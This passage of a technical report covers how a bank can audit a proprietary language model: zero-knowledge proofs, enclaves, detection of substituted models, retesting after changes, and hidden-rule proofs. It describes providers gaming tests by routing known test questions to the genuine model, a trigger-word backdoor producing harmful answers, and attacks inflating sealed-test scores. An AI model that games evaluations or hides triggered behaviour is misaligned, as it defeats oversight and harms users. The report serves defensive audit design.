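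Luck and colleagues also examined nine earlier schemes for certifying that a hidden model is accurate or fair, or that its training protected people's privacy. Six were at least partly vulnerable to a provider that prepares for the test. In three, the suggested test data is public, so a provider could study it before committing. In the other three, the provider supplies the data the certificate depends on.

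One scheme that resists the problem, by Daniel Kang and colleagues in 2022, adds a financial incentive. The provider commits to its model and the client commits to its test set. Both put money into escrow. The client then reveals the test set, and the provider loses its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy. Another such scheme issues a fairness certificate for each customer's query, and a third also checks the queries that customers send. All three give guarantees only about the data they checked, not about new data from the same source.

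Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in the older schemes is sound. They say some, including two that prove accuracy, can easily adopt the new order of steps. They have no full solution for proofs of private training, because the provider necessarily chooses the training data.

### What a proof costs

Proofs are quick to check but slow to make. *zkComposer* gives an extreme example, in which the proof system zkGPT, running on ordinary processors, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the model had generated in less than a tenth of a second. Proving is slow partly because the proof has to account for every intermediate value, which takes far more memory than the model itself. Proofs also need exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, while graphics chips are built for low-precision arithmetic.

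Systems that run on GPUs are much faster. Xia and colleagues report the figures for zkLLM below, and Solberg reports those for Sable and FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. Each system used one GPU, but the GPUs and security settings differed, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model size | What it proves | Time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Yes |
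| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | A score on 512 tokens | 131 s | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | A whole reply, with its prompt, of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | The next token after 1,024 tokens | About 9 s | Yes |

zkLLMPoT comes closest to what the bank needs, because its designers built it for audits. The auditor chooses a score, the provider commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor send the test. Models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights took 41 to 59 seconds, and the auditor could check each proof in under half a second. The provider also has to compute the commitment, which would take roughly half an hour for 13 billion weights, but only once per model.

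These times are estimates, because Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof of a real model. They measured the main operations separately on made-up numbers of the right size and added up the results. Their score normally measures how probable a given text is under the model. The bank could use it to check how likely a model is to give a particular refusal, but R1 concerns the replies the model actually writes.

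At 131 seconds per question, a test with 3,000 questions would take one GPU about four and a half days. That is acceptable for a test that the provider runs once per version and can split among many GPUs, although 131 seconds per reply would be intolerable for a chatbot that had to prove each one while the customer waited. The price is also modest. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, or $192 for 3,000 requests, but this is for proofs that do not hide the weights.

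FlashProve shows that a provider can also hide a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (2025). By default, it checks one token per proof, and at that rate one GPU would need about 48 days to check every token of 3,000 replies of 150 tokens each. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also does not check random word choices, so it could not rule out that a provider had picked its best run.

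Proofs for frontier models are still some way off. These models can accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, while FlashProve's proofs cover 1,024 and Sable's up to 16,384. The work grows faster than the length of the text, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Many newer models also generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the proof would have to cover those tokens too. Memory is another limit, as FlashProve already needs about 260 GB on the host machine in addition to GPU memory.

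These systems also convert the model into a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can differ slightly between machines. The proof covers only this version, not the original. The two versions sometimes choose different tokens, and one different token can change the rest of a reply. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg's whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

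Converting a model to whole numbers may reduce its overall ability only slightly. On two newer Qwen models, Solberg's version stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the bank could not assume that the conversion would preserve R2 equally well. The provider would also have to serve the whole-number version to the bank's customers, because otherwise the proof would be about a different model from the one they use. The same commitment could then help identify the model in service.

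Some methods need less computation but don't keep the model fully secret. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveals a small part for checking. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. But the client receives some of the model's weights with each check, which rules the method out for a provider that wants to keep all of them secret.

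### Hiding both sides

To hide the bank's questions as well, somebody or something other than the provider has to run the model. Luck and colleagues mention secure computation between several parties as one option. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system. A regulator uses secure computation to test a company's model for fairness without seeing the model or having to show the company the test data. If the model passes, the regulator signs a hash of it. Customers also get their predictions by secure computation, and accept them only if the model matches the signed hash.

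The design would suit the bank well, but secure computation is still far too slow for most uses of a language model, even when both sides follow the rules. Segal and colleagues assume that the company may cheat, so the computation also has to check that the company entered the right weights. Hashing 7 billion one-byte weights inside a garbled circuit would require sending about 80 terabytes.

*pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) combines zero-knowledge proofs with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. The tester encrypts its test data, and the developer runs the private part of the model on it without being able to read it. An outside server runs the rest, and the developer proves that the work was correct. The method is for image-recognition networks and requires the developer to make part of the model public, which a provider of a proprietary language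 model might not accept.

An enclave could also make the proof. The provider would load its weights and the bank its questions, and the enclave would return the replies to the bank with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced them. The bank could check this proof without trusting the chip. Someone who broke the enclave could steal the questions or the weights but could not fake the result. The enclave trials so far relied on the chip's signature to show which weights produced the replies.

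Such a combination would be much slower than an enclave alone. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a run as to carry it out. The enclave could also slow proving by more than the few percent it slows ordinary text generation, because a prover may have to move much more data between the processor and the GPU.

For now, the bank could divide the work between the two methods. Questions for R1 are easy to replace and reveal little, so the bank can use them in a zero-knowledge test if the provider's model is small enough. The enclave is better for the R2 and R3 questions, which are harder to write and reveal more about the bank's procedures.

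## Checking that the certified model is the one in use

A car's roadworthiness certificate shows the chassis number so that an owner can't have one car tested and drive another. The provider's certificate identifies version 4.2 by a hash of its weights, but the bank never sees those weights. Its customers send messages to an internet address and get text back. Unless the bank can check that the model answering at that address has weights matching the hash, the provider's 3,000 clean tests are no evidence about the answers customers get.

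*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signing every claim about a model together with a hash of the model file. This would stop anyone from attaching a good certificate to a different file, although the paper reports no experiments. The bank would still need to know which file produced an answer.

### What can differ

The provider, or a cloud company that resells its model, could change any of these without changing the model's name:

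| Component | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Weights | A smaller or older model answers instead of version 4.2 |
| Compression | The provider stores each weight with fewer bits |
| System prompt | The provider adds hidden instructions to every conversation |
| Tools and documents | The model can search a new source or call a new program |
| Filters | The provider loosens the program that blocks risky replies |
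| Routing | One question in ten goes to a cheaper model |

Some of these changes save money. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Others may be honest attempts to improve the service, but the certificate no longer describes the result.

### Attestation at each connection

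If the provider runs the model in an enclave, the bank's software can check the attestation every time it connects. The AI company Cohere sells such a service, described in its *Verifying Your Deployment*. Before each connection, a program on the customer's side makes the same checks the bank would make before a secret test in an enclave, and it sends nothing if any check fails. Cohere's app also shows a green shield beside each model, but the company warns customers not to rely on it, because nothing links the shield to the connection that carried a particular request.

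This method detects a change before the bank sends its first question, but only in components that the attestation covers. Cohere's guide lists the firmware, operating system and inference software, but doesn't separately list the weights or the provider's system prompt. The bank should ask for hashes of both and compare the weights hash with its certificate. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a service like this ran about 3% slower with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% slower with one.

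The hash also has to be of the file that the provider runs. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on the Hugging Face website. None recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the compressed file exactly from the original weights, so a signature on the original does not verify the version people use. The main obstacle was missing documentation, because when they supplied two unrecorded settings for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on a common type of processor. A provider can avoid the problem by testing the compressed version and putting its hash in the certificate.

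### Proofs of single answers

A bank that doesn't want to rely on the chip makers could ask for a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a system for proprietary models that leaves the provider's normal software unchanged, while earlier provers needed a whole-number version of the model. The provider commits to its weights, number format, hidden system prompt and rule for choosing words. After each answer, a separate program proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation agree with the commitment. If the provider sent the question to a cheaper model, every part would disagree with the commitment and the check would almost certainly fail. The check would also fail if the provider changed the system prompt, and a random number supplied by the client prevents the provider from replaying an old answer.

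With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass the check. Lowering that tolerance to 10% makes proving about 6.6 times slower. Filters that run as separate models need their own commitments.

The system is far from ready for a large chatbot. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet proved that this version keeps the weights secret. Methods that need less computation give weaker evidence. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds about 1% to the running time of a 13-billion-weight model and reports a detection rate of 96%, but does not prove that the whole computation was correct.

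### Comparing answers from outside

Attestation and proofs need the provider's cooperation. Cai and colleagues studied what a customer can find out without it. They compared open models with compressed versions of them. They also considered a provider that mixes answers from two models, or recognises test questions and sends them to the genuine model.

Most methods for detecting a substituted model failed. Classifiers trained on 10,000 samples of each version's writing could not tell compressed models from the originals, with accuracies between 48.7% and 51.7%. When asked what it was, a model gave its family name at best, and a hidden instruction could change the answer. Benchmark scores did not reliably distinguish the versions either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its compressed version 77.8%, and the compressed version scored higher on a set of difficult science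 questions. A statistical test of whether two sets of answers came from the same model worked better when the provider replaced all of a large model's answers. When the provider replaced only 20%, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate for an honest provider.

Newer tests do better when the auditor has a copy of the claimed model. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's choice of temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the answers together, so the test adjusts for a common shift and counts the answers that still look odd. In 13 of 16 settings, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that replaced 10% of its answers, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. In one of the other three, the substitute was an older version of the same model,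 served by its developer. The test almost never caught it, but did so 42% of the time when the auditor fixed the temperature and kept the replies short. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. At that rate, a weekly test could produce three or four false alarms a year, so the bank would have to repeat the test before accusing the provider.

The bank has no copy of a proprietary model, but if it rents the model through a cloud company, it can compare that service with the provider's own. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. A match shows that the cloud company offers the same model as the provider, but the provider's own service could still be running a different model from the certified one.

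The bank can also compare a service's current behaviour with its past behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost 14 cents a year per service. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. In the live services, it flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights and none in OpenAI's 19 services. No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details.

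This is a cheap way for the bank to detect changes to the model, but it cannot show whether the model matched the certificate on the first day or whether a change affects R2. It also needs an API that reports token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on one large gateway provided.

### Repeating the same behaviour test

The bank could instead rerun a fixed set of questions and check whether the violation rate has changed. With 300 questions that the model previously passed, the bank would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the rate had risen to 1%, and a 78% chance if it had risen to 0.5%. The judge and its instructions must stay the same, because changing them can also change the measured rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording one judge's instructions moved DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful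 responses between 13.3% and 37.5%.

A model can pass the same test even after the system around it has changed. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, divided a deployed system into six components: the model, the system prompt, the tools, the document search, the supporting software and the program that edits replies. They changed one component at a time and collected 7,560 scored answers from three pairs of models. Simple rules accepted 88.6% of the answers from altered systems, a small AI judge accepted 89.3%, and GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%.

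The title's claim about stronger judges is less secure than these figures suggest, because the judges also accepted more answers from the unaltered system. The gap between unaltered and altered systems was 9.0 points with the rules, 10.6 with the small judge and 5.6 with GPT-5-nano. All three gaps are small because most of the altered systems still gave correct answers, and the judges were assessing correctness. Asking GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering didn't help. It flagged 54.0% of answers from the unaltered system and 52.6% of those from systems with an altered prompt.

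The most worrying experiment added a hidden instruction that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. On ordinary questions, the altered systems made the same decisions as the originals at least 96.6% of the time. On 58 questions containing the trigger, they gave harmful answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. If such a trigger occurred in one question in 10,000, the bank would need to ask 10,000 random questions on average to encounter it once.

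Su and colleagues recommend publishing a hash of each component alongside the test scores. In their main experiment the hashes exposed every change, because each one affected a component on the list. When the researchers hid the same instruction in the chat template, the text that formats a conversation for the model, every hash still matched, because the template was not on the list. Harmless rewording of the system prompt also caused a mismatch, so someone has to investigate each mismatch. The hashes came from the system's own records, which a dishonest provider could forge unless an enclave produced them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) likewise recommends keeping commitments, which do not establish quality, separate from test scores, which do not establish identity.

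### When the bank makes the change

Even an honest provider with perfect attestation cannot certify what the bank does to the model afterwards. A new system prompt, further training or an added tool can take the model outside the conditions the provider tested.

System prompts can have large effects on a model's behaviour. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of models that operate a phone, GPT-5.5 took unsafe actions in 9.0% of cases with a strict prompt and 25.5% with a minimal one. The scoring rules changed with the prompt, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference.

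Further training on harmless data can weaken safeguards. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found that such training raised the success rate of attacks on guard models, which screen messages for harm, from 9.2% to 17.1%. A bank that trains its own filter on customer conversations could have the same problem. But the measured change in safety can depend on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that training an 8-billion-weight Llama model on school mathematics made it look much safer on one benchmark and less safe on another.

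Tools give a model new ways to break a rule. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests with and without tools, in finance and three other fields. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut the figure from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B. The requests in the versions with tools also named the tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap. Proprietary models have the same weakness. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested them on harmful requests with images, and the average rate at which they failed to refuse rose from 22.1% without tools to 26.3% with them. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

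Averages can hide large shifts in individual models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 tests on six leading models, using each with three kinds of software that organise a model's work. Two kinds changed the average safety score by less than two points. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. On questions that tempt a model to flatter the user, the third kind lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The bank therefore can't apply a correction measured on another model and has to test its own set-up.

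### Expiry dates and re-testing

Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, and the bank might start avoiding useful updates. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes listing the components on which each test result depends and how much it depends on them. The size of a change then determines what happens to the result:

| Dependence on the changed component | Tiny change | Minor change | Major change |
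|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the result still holds. "Retest" lets the bank continue its existing use until a deadline, but not extend that use. "Invalid" means the result no longer supports the rule. If nobody listed the dependencies, anything more than a tiny change triggers a retest. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) has a similar rule, under which a result can be reused only if its list of dependencies is complete and none of them has changed.

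Srivastava has not tested the scheme and describes the table as an illustrative default. The scheme also does not handle a long series of tiny changes, so the bank would need to limit how many it accepts before retesting.

Each result also has a review date and can have a final expiry date, and permission to use the model cannot outlast the results behind it. The dates also allow for changes that no notice would mention, such as a shift in what customers ask. Srivastava lets each organisation choose the dates, and the bank has little evidence to guide that choice. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per service per year, so a yearly review is too infrequent to be the only safeguard. The bank could combine it with the provider's contractual notice of changes, an hourly check for changes, and an automatic run of 300 questions whenever that check raises an alarm.

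Logs of past sessions can sometimes shorten a retest. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, replay an agent's logged sessions and rerun only those that a change would affect. In one experiment, a log of 7,200 sessions was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two new safety checks. Rerunning the sessions that each check would have blocked led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent.

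### The bank adds a tool

Suppose the bank wants its model to look up payments. The customer gives a reference number, and a tool returns the recipient's registered name, their account number and the payment's status, either "sent" or "pending". The bank's server rejects any reference that doesn't belong to the customer, whatever the model requests. Adding the tool is a major change, and the bank must decide which of its three checks to repeat.

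The tool is relevant to R1, the limit on personal data. A customer who paid someone by phone number might not know that person's full name or account number, and the model can now reveal them. If the tool's description appears in every conversation, the bank should retest R1 on a random sample of all its traffic, and 598 conversations without a failure would be enough.

The bank may need fewer tests if the app offers the tool only in conversations about payments, say 15% of the total. Suppose no other kind of question is more than three times as common in the bank's traffic as in the provider's tests. The certificate then ensures that the other conversations contribute at most 0.299 percentage points to the overall violation rate, which R1 limits to 0.5%. Payment conversations can therefore have a violation rate of up to 1.34%, and 223 tests with no violations would establish that the rate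 is no higher, with at least 90% confidence overall. If other questions could be up to five times as common instead of three, their contribution could take up almost the whole 0.5%, and the bank would need over 40,000 tests of payment conversations with no violations. Retesting across all its traffic would take far fewer tests.

The tool is critical for R2, the ban on revealing fraud reviews, because customers often ask about a review by asking where their money is, and the model will now answer that question differently. The bank can first check that the tool gives identical outputs for two copies of a payment record, one with a review and one without. That rules out a leak from the tool, but the model may still word "pending" differently when the account record shows a review. The bank should therefore repeat all 600 pairs of questions in the enclave, using a copy of the tool that returns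 invented payments.

For R3, the answer depends on where the bank keeps the secret amount. Suppose the model's instructions don't contain the amount and the bank's own filter blocks any reply that does. The tool doesn't return the amount or change the filter, so an engineer can review the tool's code and leave the old test in place. If a later version let the model try out payments before making them, a fraudster could ask about $7,000, then $8,000, until one was held. The old test would be invalid, and the bank would need a new one with customers who make several attempts.

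The bank should finish the R1 and R2 tests before it switches the tool on, because the old results cover only the app without it.

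## What the answers reveal, and how a secret policy can be audited

Enclaves, two-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs hide what goes into a check, but somebody has to learn the result, which reveals something about the inputs. Suppose Ann and Ben use a perfectly secure protocol to compute their average salary. If Ann earns $40,000 and the average is $45,000, she knows that Ben earns $50,000. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022), which studies salary calculations, describes a common standard that the result should not let anyone narrow another person's input to one value or a handful. A trusted third party or a secure chip that announces the same result leaks the same information, as *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) points out.

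### Finding a confidential rate in ten questions

Suppose the provider's confidential violation rate is one of the 1,000 values from 0.01% to 10.00%, and the bank can choose a new limit for every check. The bank first asks whether the rate is at most 5.00%, then 2.50%, 1.25% and 0.62%, and gets a pass each time. Limits of 0.31% and 0.47% fail. Limits of 0.55%, 0.51%, 0.49% and 0.48% pass, which leaves 0.48% as the only possible value. Each answer roughly halves the possibilities, so ten answers can distinguish up to 2^10 = 1,024 values.

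An honest question usually reveals less. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) measures how much uncertainty about a secret remains, on average, for each input an attacker might choose. If all 1,000 rates are equally likely, the question about 5.00% gives the bank one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can give on average. The question the bank needs for R1, whether the rate is at most 0.50%, gives about 0.29 bits on average, because the answer will probably be no. A yes would reveal much more, since it would cut the 1,000 possible rates to 50.

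The provider can search for the bank's secrets in the same way. Suppose the bank rejects a version with a rate of 0.9%, then one at 0.6%, and accepts a third at 0.4%. If the provider knows R1 was the reason for the rejections, it knows the limit is at least 0.4% and below 0.6%.

Asking for a fix can reveal even more. If the bank complains that the model told a customer a $7,900 payment would go through without extra checks, the provider can guess that the amount in R3 is slightly higher. The bank could instead send an example with an invented amount, or block such replies with its own filter without telling the provider. If even the subject of a rule is secret, a filter may be the only safe choice, but then the provider never learns that its model has a problem.

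### Why every useful answer reveals something

Farokhi and Nair (2020) proved in *Non-Stochastic Private Function Evaluation* that if neither side learns anything new about the other's secret from an answer, both could have worked out that answer beforehand. Suppose the bank learns nothing new about the provider's rate from the verdict. Then every rate the bank thinks possible must lead to the same verdict, because otherwise the verdict would rule some of them out. So the bank could have predicted the verdict from its own limit. By the same reasoning, if the provider learns nothing new about the bank's limit, it could have predicted the verdict from its own rate.

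If the public certificate gives an upper bound of 0.2%, and everybody knows that no bank sets a limit below 0.3%, the verdict is always a pass and nobody needs a protocol to find it.

The proof covers answers that involve no randomness. Adding noise can make an answer less revealing, but an answer unrelated to the provider's rate would be useless to the bank. The two sides can therefore only choose how much to reveal and to whom.

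Farokhi and Nair also show that, by their measure, an answer with k possible values leaks at most log₂ k bits, so allowing fewer values limits the leak. A pass or fail leaks at most one bit, and a report that puts the rate in one of four bands leaks at most two. An unlikely answer can still narrow down the secret by more than this. In the example above, a pass at 0.50% leaves one value in twenty, which narrows down the secret by 4.3 bits.

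### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to allow fewer questions. With three questions instead of ten, the bank could narrow the 1,000 rates only to about 125. The audit agreement would be stricter, allowing only one check per rule for each model version. Each new version also has a new rate, so old answers become much less useful. The drawback is that a bank cannot simply try again if it enters the wrong limit or has to change it after an incident.

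A provider that hears the results of the bank's secret tests can also learn too much over time. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studies AI systems that repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its test results, and measures the leak by the length of the feedback. A hundred pass-or-fail answers leak at most 100 bits, but a hundred answers that each give one of 1,024 scores could leak 1,000 bits. For example, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition for solving puzzles with AI, acknowledged a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

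*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) reports an experiment in which an attacker sent 8,000 queries to a sealed test of 200 items and saw only the scores. When the test returned every score, the attacker inflated its result in all 20 runs. The attack stayed below the threshold for success when the test rounded its scores, reported only clear improvements, drew a fresh sample each time or released a single score. A larger test also helped, and the attack never succeeded when the test had at least 3,200 items.

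How quickly the required test size grows with the number of submissions depends on the type of feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers tests that report the best score so far. With a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If submitters can weight the criteria as they like, and there are enough criteria, it grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions need a test ten times as large. If the bank gives the provider any feedback, it should therefore give one verdict for the whole test rather than a score for each rule.

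Another defence is to make the bank fix its limits in advance. The bank gives the provider a salted hash of the limits, and each check confirms that the limits match the hash. This prevents the search above, because the bank can no longer base its next limit on the last answer. Even if it committed to ten different limits for the same rate, only 11 combinations of answers would be possible, since a rate that meets one limit also meets every looser one. Ten limits chosen in advance would narrow the rate to about 91 of the 1,000 possible values, whereas ten chosen one at a time would narrow it to one. The contract should allow a few new commitments, because the bank will sometimes have good reasons to change its policy.

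Adding noise makes the answers less exact. Suppose the protocol adds a random amount between −0.05 and +0.05 percentage points to the provider's rate before comparing it with the limit. A model with a 0.48% rate would then fail R1 about 30% of the time, and one with a 0.53% rate would pass 20% of the time. If the protocol drew new noise for every question, the bank could repeat one question until the errors averaged out. If it drew the noise once, the bank could use ten questions to find only the altered rate, leaving the true rate uncertain by 0.05 points either way. The two sides also have to draw the noise jointly, or one of them could choose an amount in its own favour. Farokhi and Nair mention a more general concern, that randomness in financial audits could make fraud harder to detect.

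Noise works better for protecting single records. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes a method in which a program adds noise once to a threshold and separately to each count it compares with that threshold. It answers "below" until a count comes out above, then stops or starts again with fresh noise. The amount of data it needs grows with the square root of the number of "above" answers, but only with the logarithm of the total number of questions. That would suit a weekly check that rarely raises an alarm. But this kind of noise hides whether any one conversation is in the data, not the overall rate that the provider wants to keep secret.

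Finally, the protocol can show the verdict to the bank alone, as garbled circuits do. The provider then learns nothing from the protocol, though it may still draw conclusions if the bank cancels the contract soon afterwards. But if a failure entitles the bank to a refund, the provider has to take the bank's word that the model failed.

### Proving that a hidden rule gave the verdict

An auditor who knows the rule could confirm the verdict, but could also leak it. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) give an example in *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*. Goethe wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for a new poem, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

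Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. In their simplest example, a seller commits to a hidden price and a buyer makes an offer. If the offer is too low, the seller proves this without revealing the price.

The bank could do the same with its limit for R1, if the provider were willing to tell it the rate. In hundredths of a percent, the limit is 50, or 110010 in binary. The bank commits to each of the six digits separately. One public number stands for 0 and another for 1. For each digit, the bank raises the matching number to a secret power and sends the result. The results look random, and the bank cannot change a digit later because it would need to find powers of both public numbers that give the same result, which is too hard to compute.

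The provider gives its rate, 0.48%, or 48 hundredths of a percent. The bank proves that the first two binary digits of its limit are both 1 by proving that it knows the secret powers, without revealing them. Every six-digit binary number that starts with 11 is at least 48, so the provider knows that its model passed. It also learns that the limit is between 48 and 63, which follows from the verdict and the number of digits. Other rates require slightly more complicated proofs, such as proving that at least one of several digits is 1 without showing which.

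### A draft standard for hidden rules

Outsiders may want the same assurance. Suppose the bank lets an AI agent issue refunds, and a payment company sends the money. The bank keeps its refund rules secret because some customers would file false claims for $49 if they knew it never reviews claims under $50. The payment company wants evidence that the rules allowed each refund, and a regulator or an insurer might want it too.

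ERC-8354, the draft that Fatonie and colleagues published in July 2026, is meant for cases like this on the Ethereum blockchain. For the refunds, it would work as follows:

1. The bank hashes its rules and records the hash in a public registry under a version number.
2. The agent proposes a refund, say $80 to a certain account. The bank's server compares the refund with the rules, so the agent never sees them.
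3. If the rules allow the refund, the server produces a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden rules match the registered hash and that applying them to this refund gives "allow".
4. The server sends the proof with an approval that identifies the agent, the version of the rules, the refund, who may use the approval, when it expires and a single-use number.
5. The payment company's program hashes the refund it is about to send and checks that the hash matches the approval. It also checks the user, the expiry time, the proof and whether it has seen the number before. If everything is in order, it records the number and sends the money.

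The single-use number stops anyone from collecting the same refund twice. The proof has to derive it from the action and a running count, because a server that could choose the number freely could issue many valid approvals for one refund. Pending blockchain transactions are public, so without a named user a stranger could copy an approval and use it first.

Fatonie and colleagues told a reviewer of the draft that a signed message saying "allowed" would require the payment company to trust the bank. A proof prevents the bank from making a quiet exception for a friend of the manager, but the bank could still have written the exception into the rules beforehand, and the payment company would never know.

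### Why the proof covers an interpreter

The draft requires a fixed interpreter, a general program that reads the rules as secret data and applies them. The verification key, which is the data a checker uses to test proofs, therefore stays the same when the rules change. If the server instead built a separate circuit for each set of rules, each circuit would need its own key. A bank that changed its rules every week would need 52 new keys a year, and everyone who checks its proofs would have to install each one. The interpreter's proofs take more computation because it has to be able to handle any rule, but the bank does that extra computation on its own computers.

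The published code had not reached this point in August. It could produce a real proof that a blockchain contract accepted, but the proof showed only that an action was on a committed list of allowed actions. Fatonie and colleagues wrote on 5 August that the interpreter was the intended design and "not yet the demonstrated one", and that nobody had audited the code. The project that maintains Ethereum proposals has since merged the text, which is still a draft.

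### Short rules and repeated attempts

The registry holds a plain hash of the rules, so an auditor who receives the rules can hash them and compare the results. A plain hash does not hide a policy as short as R3, so the draft requires owners of easily guessed rules to add a salt (a random string) before hashing.

The bank should probably add a random string before hashing long policies as well. Suppose a former employee leaks last month's 200 rules and the bank responds by changing one threshold. An outsider could try each possible new amount in the leaked text until one gives the new hash. Using a fresh random string for every version prevents this. The auditor then needs the string as well as the rules, so the bank must keep both.

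An agent that can keep trying can uncover a limit in even a perfectly hidden policy. If refusals leave no record, a fraudster who controls an agent can propose $5,000, then $7,500 or $2,500 depending on the answer, and find a threshold among 10,000 whole-dollar amounts in 14 attempts. A commenter on the draft suggested recording every refusal. Fatonie and colleagues agreed that the attack works against any design in which refusals leave no record, but would leave the record-keeping to a companion standard. They also point out that having a person approve borderline cases would only slow the search to human speed. Recording refusals would not by itself stop the attempts, so the bank would also have to set a limit on them and block agents that exceed it.

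If the server takes longer to produce a proof when a complicated rule applies, an observer can also learn something about the rules by timing it. Fatonie and colleagues list this as an open problem. The server could send every reply a fixed time after the request, but then every refund would take as long as the slowest one.

### When the hidden rules are bad

Fatonie and colleagues warn that a valid proof is no evidence that the rules are sound. The rules may be discriminatory, unlawful or empty. A policy that refused refunds to everyone with a foreign surname would still produce valid proofs. Gabbay gives the same warning about certificates for an agent's actions.

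The interpreter can be wrong as well. If it reads "refuse above $500" as "refuse above $5,000", it will make the same mistake every time, and every proof will still be valid. Somebody has to read the interpreter's source code and check that it applies the rules as intended.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. A customer refused a refund by the bank cannot tell whether it applied a harsh rule correctly or a fair rule wrongly. Fatonie and colleagues consider this an inherent drawback of the design. They describe a policy owner that won't disclose its rules to anyone as "an unaccountable oracle with extra steps", and offer disclosure to chosen parties as a partial remedy.

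### Showing the rules to a regulator

A regulator who can already read the bank's rules in confidence could look for the surname rule without new cryptography. The commitment adds proof that the rules the regulator reads are the ones the bank used. Without it, a bank under investigation could write a new policy without the surname rule and present it as last year's. The draft encourages owners to publish who can demand the rules, on what grounds and how quickly.

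This seems to be the best available answer, but it depends on the regulator actually checking. Customers have to trust someone else's reading of the rules, and the regulator can leak secrets, as Goethe's lawyer did.

### Proving selected properties

The bank could instead prove particular facts about its policy to anyone who asks. Canetti and colleagues show that the owner of hidden rules can commit to them and prove any chosen property of them in zero knowledge. In one example, a seller offers a 50% chance of winning an item at one hidden price and the other 50% at a second hidden price. The seller proves only that the first price is no higher than the second, which is exactly the condition under which buyers have no reason to lie about what the item is worth to them.

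If the policy is written as formulas, the bank might prove that no refund rule uses the customer's name or nationality. The proof would be valid but might not rule out discrimination, because a rule about postcodes can have much the same effect.

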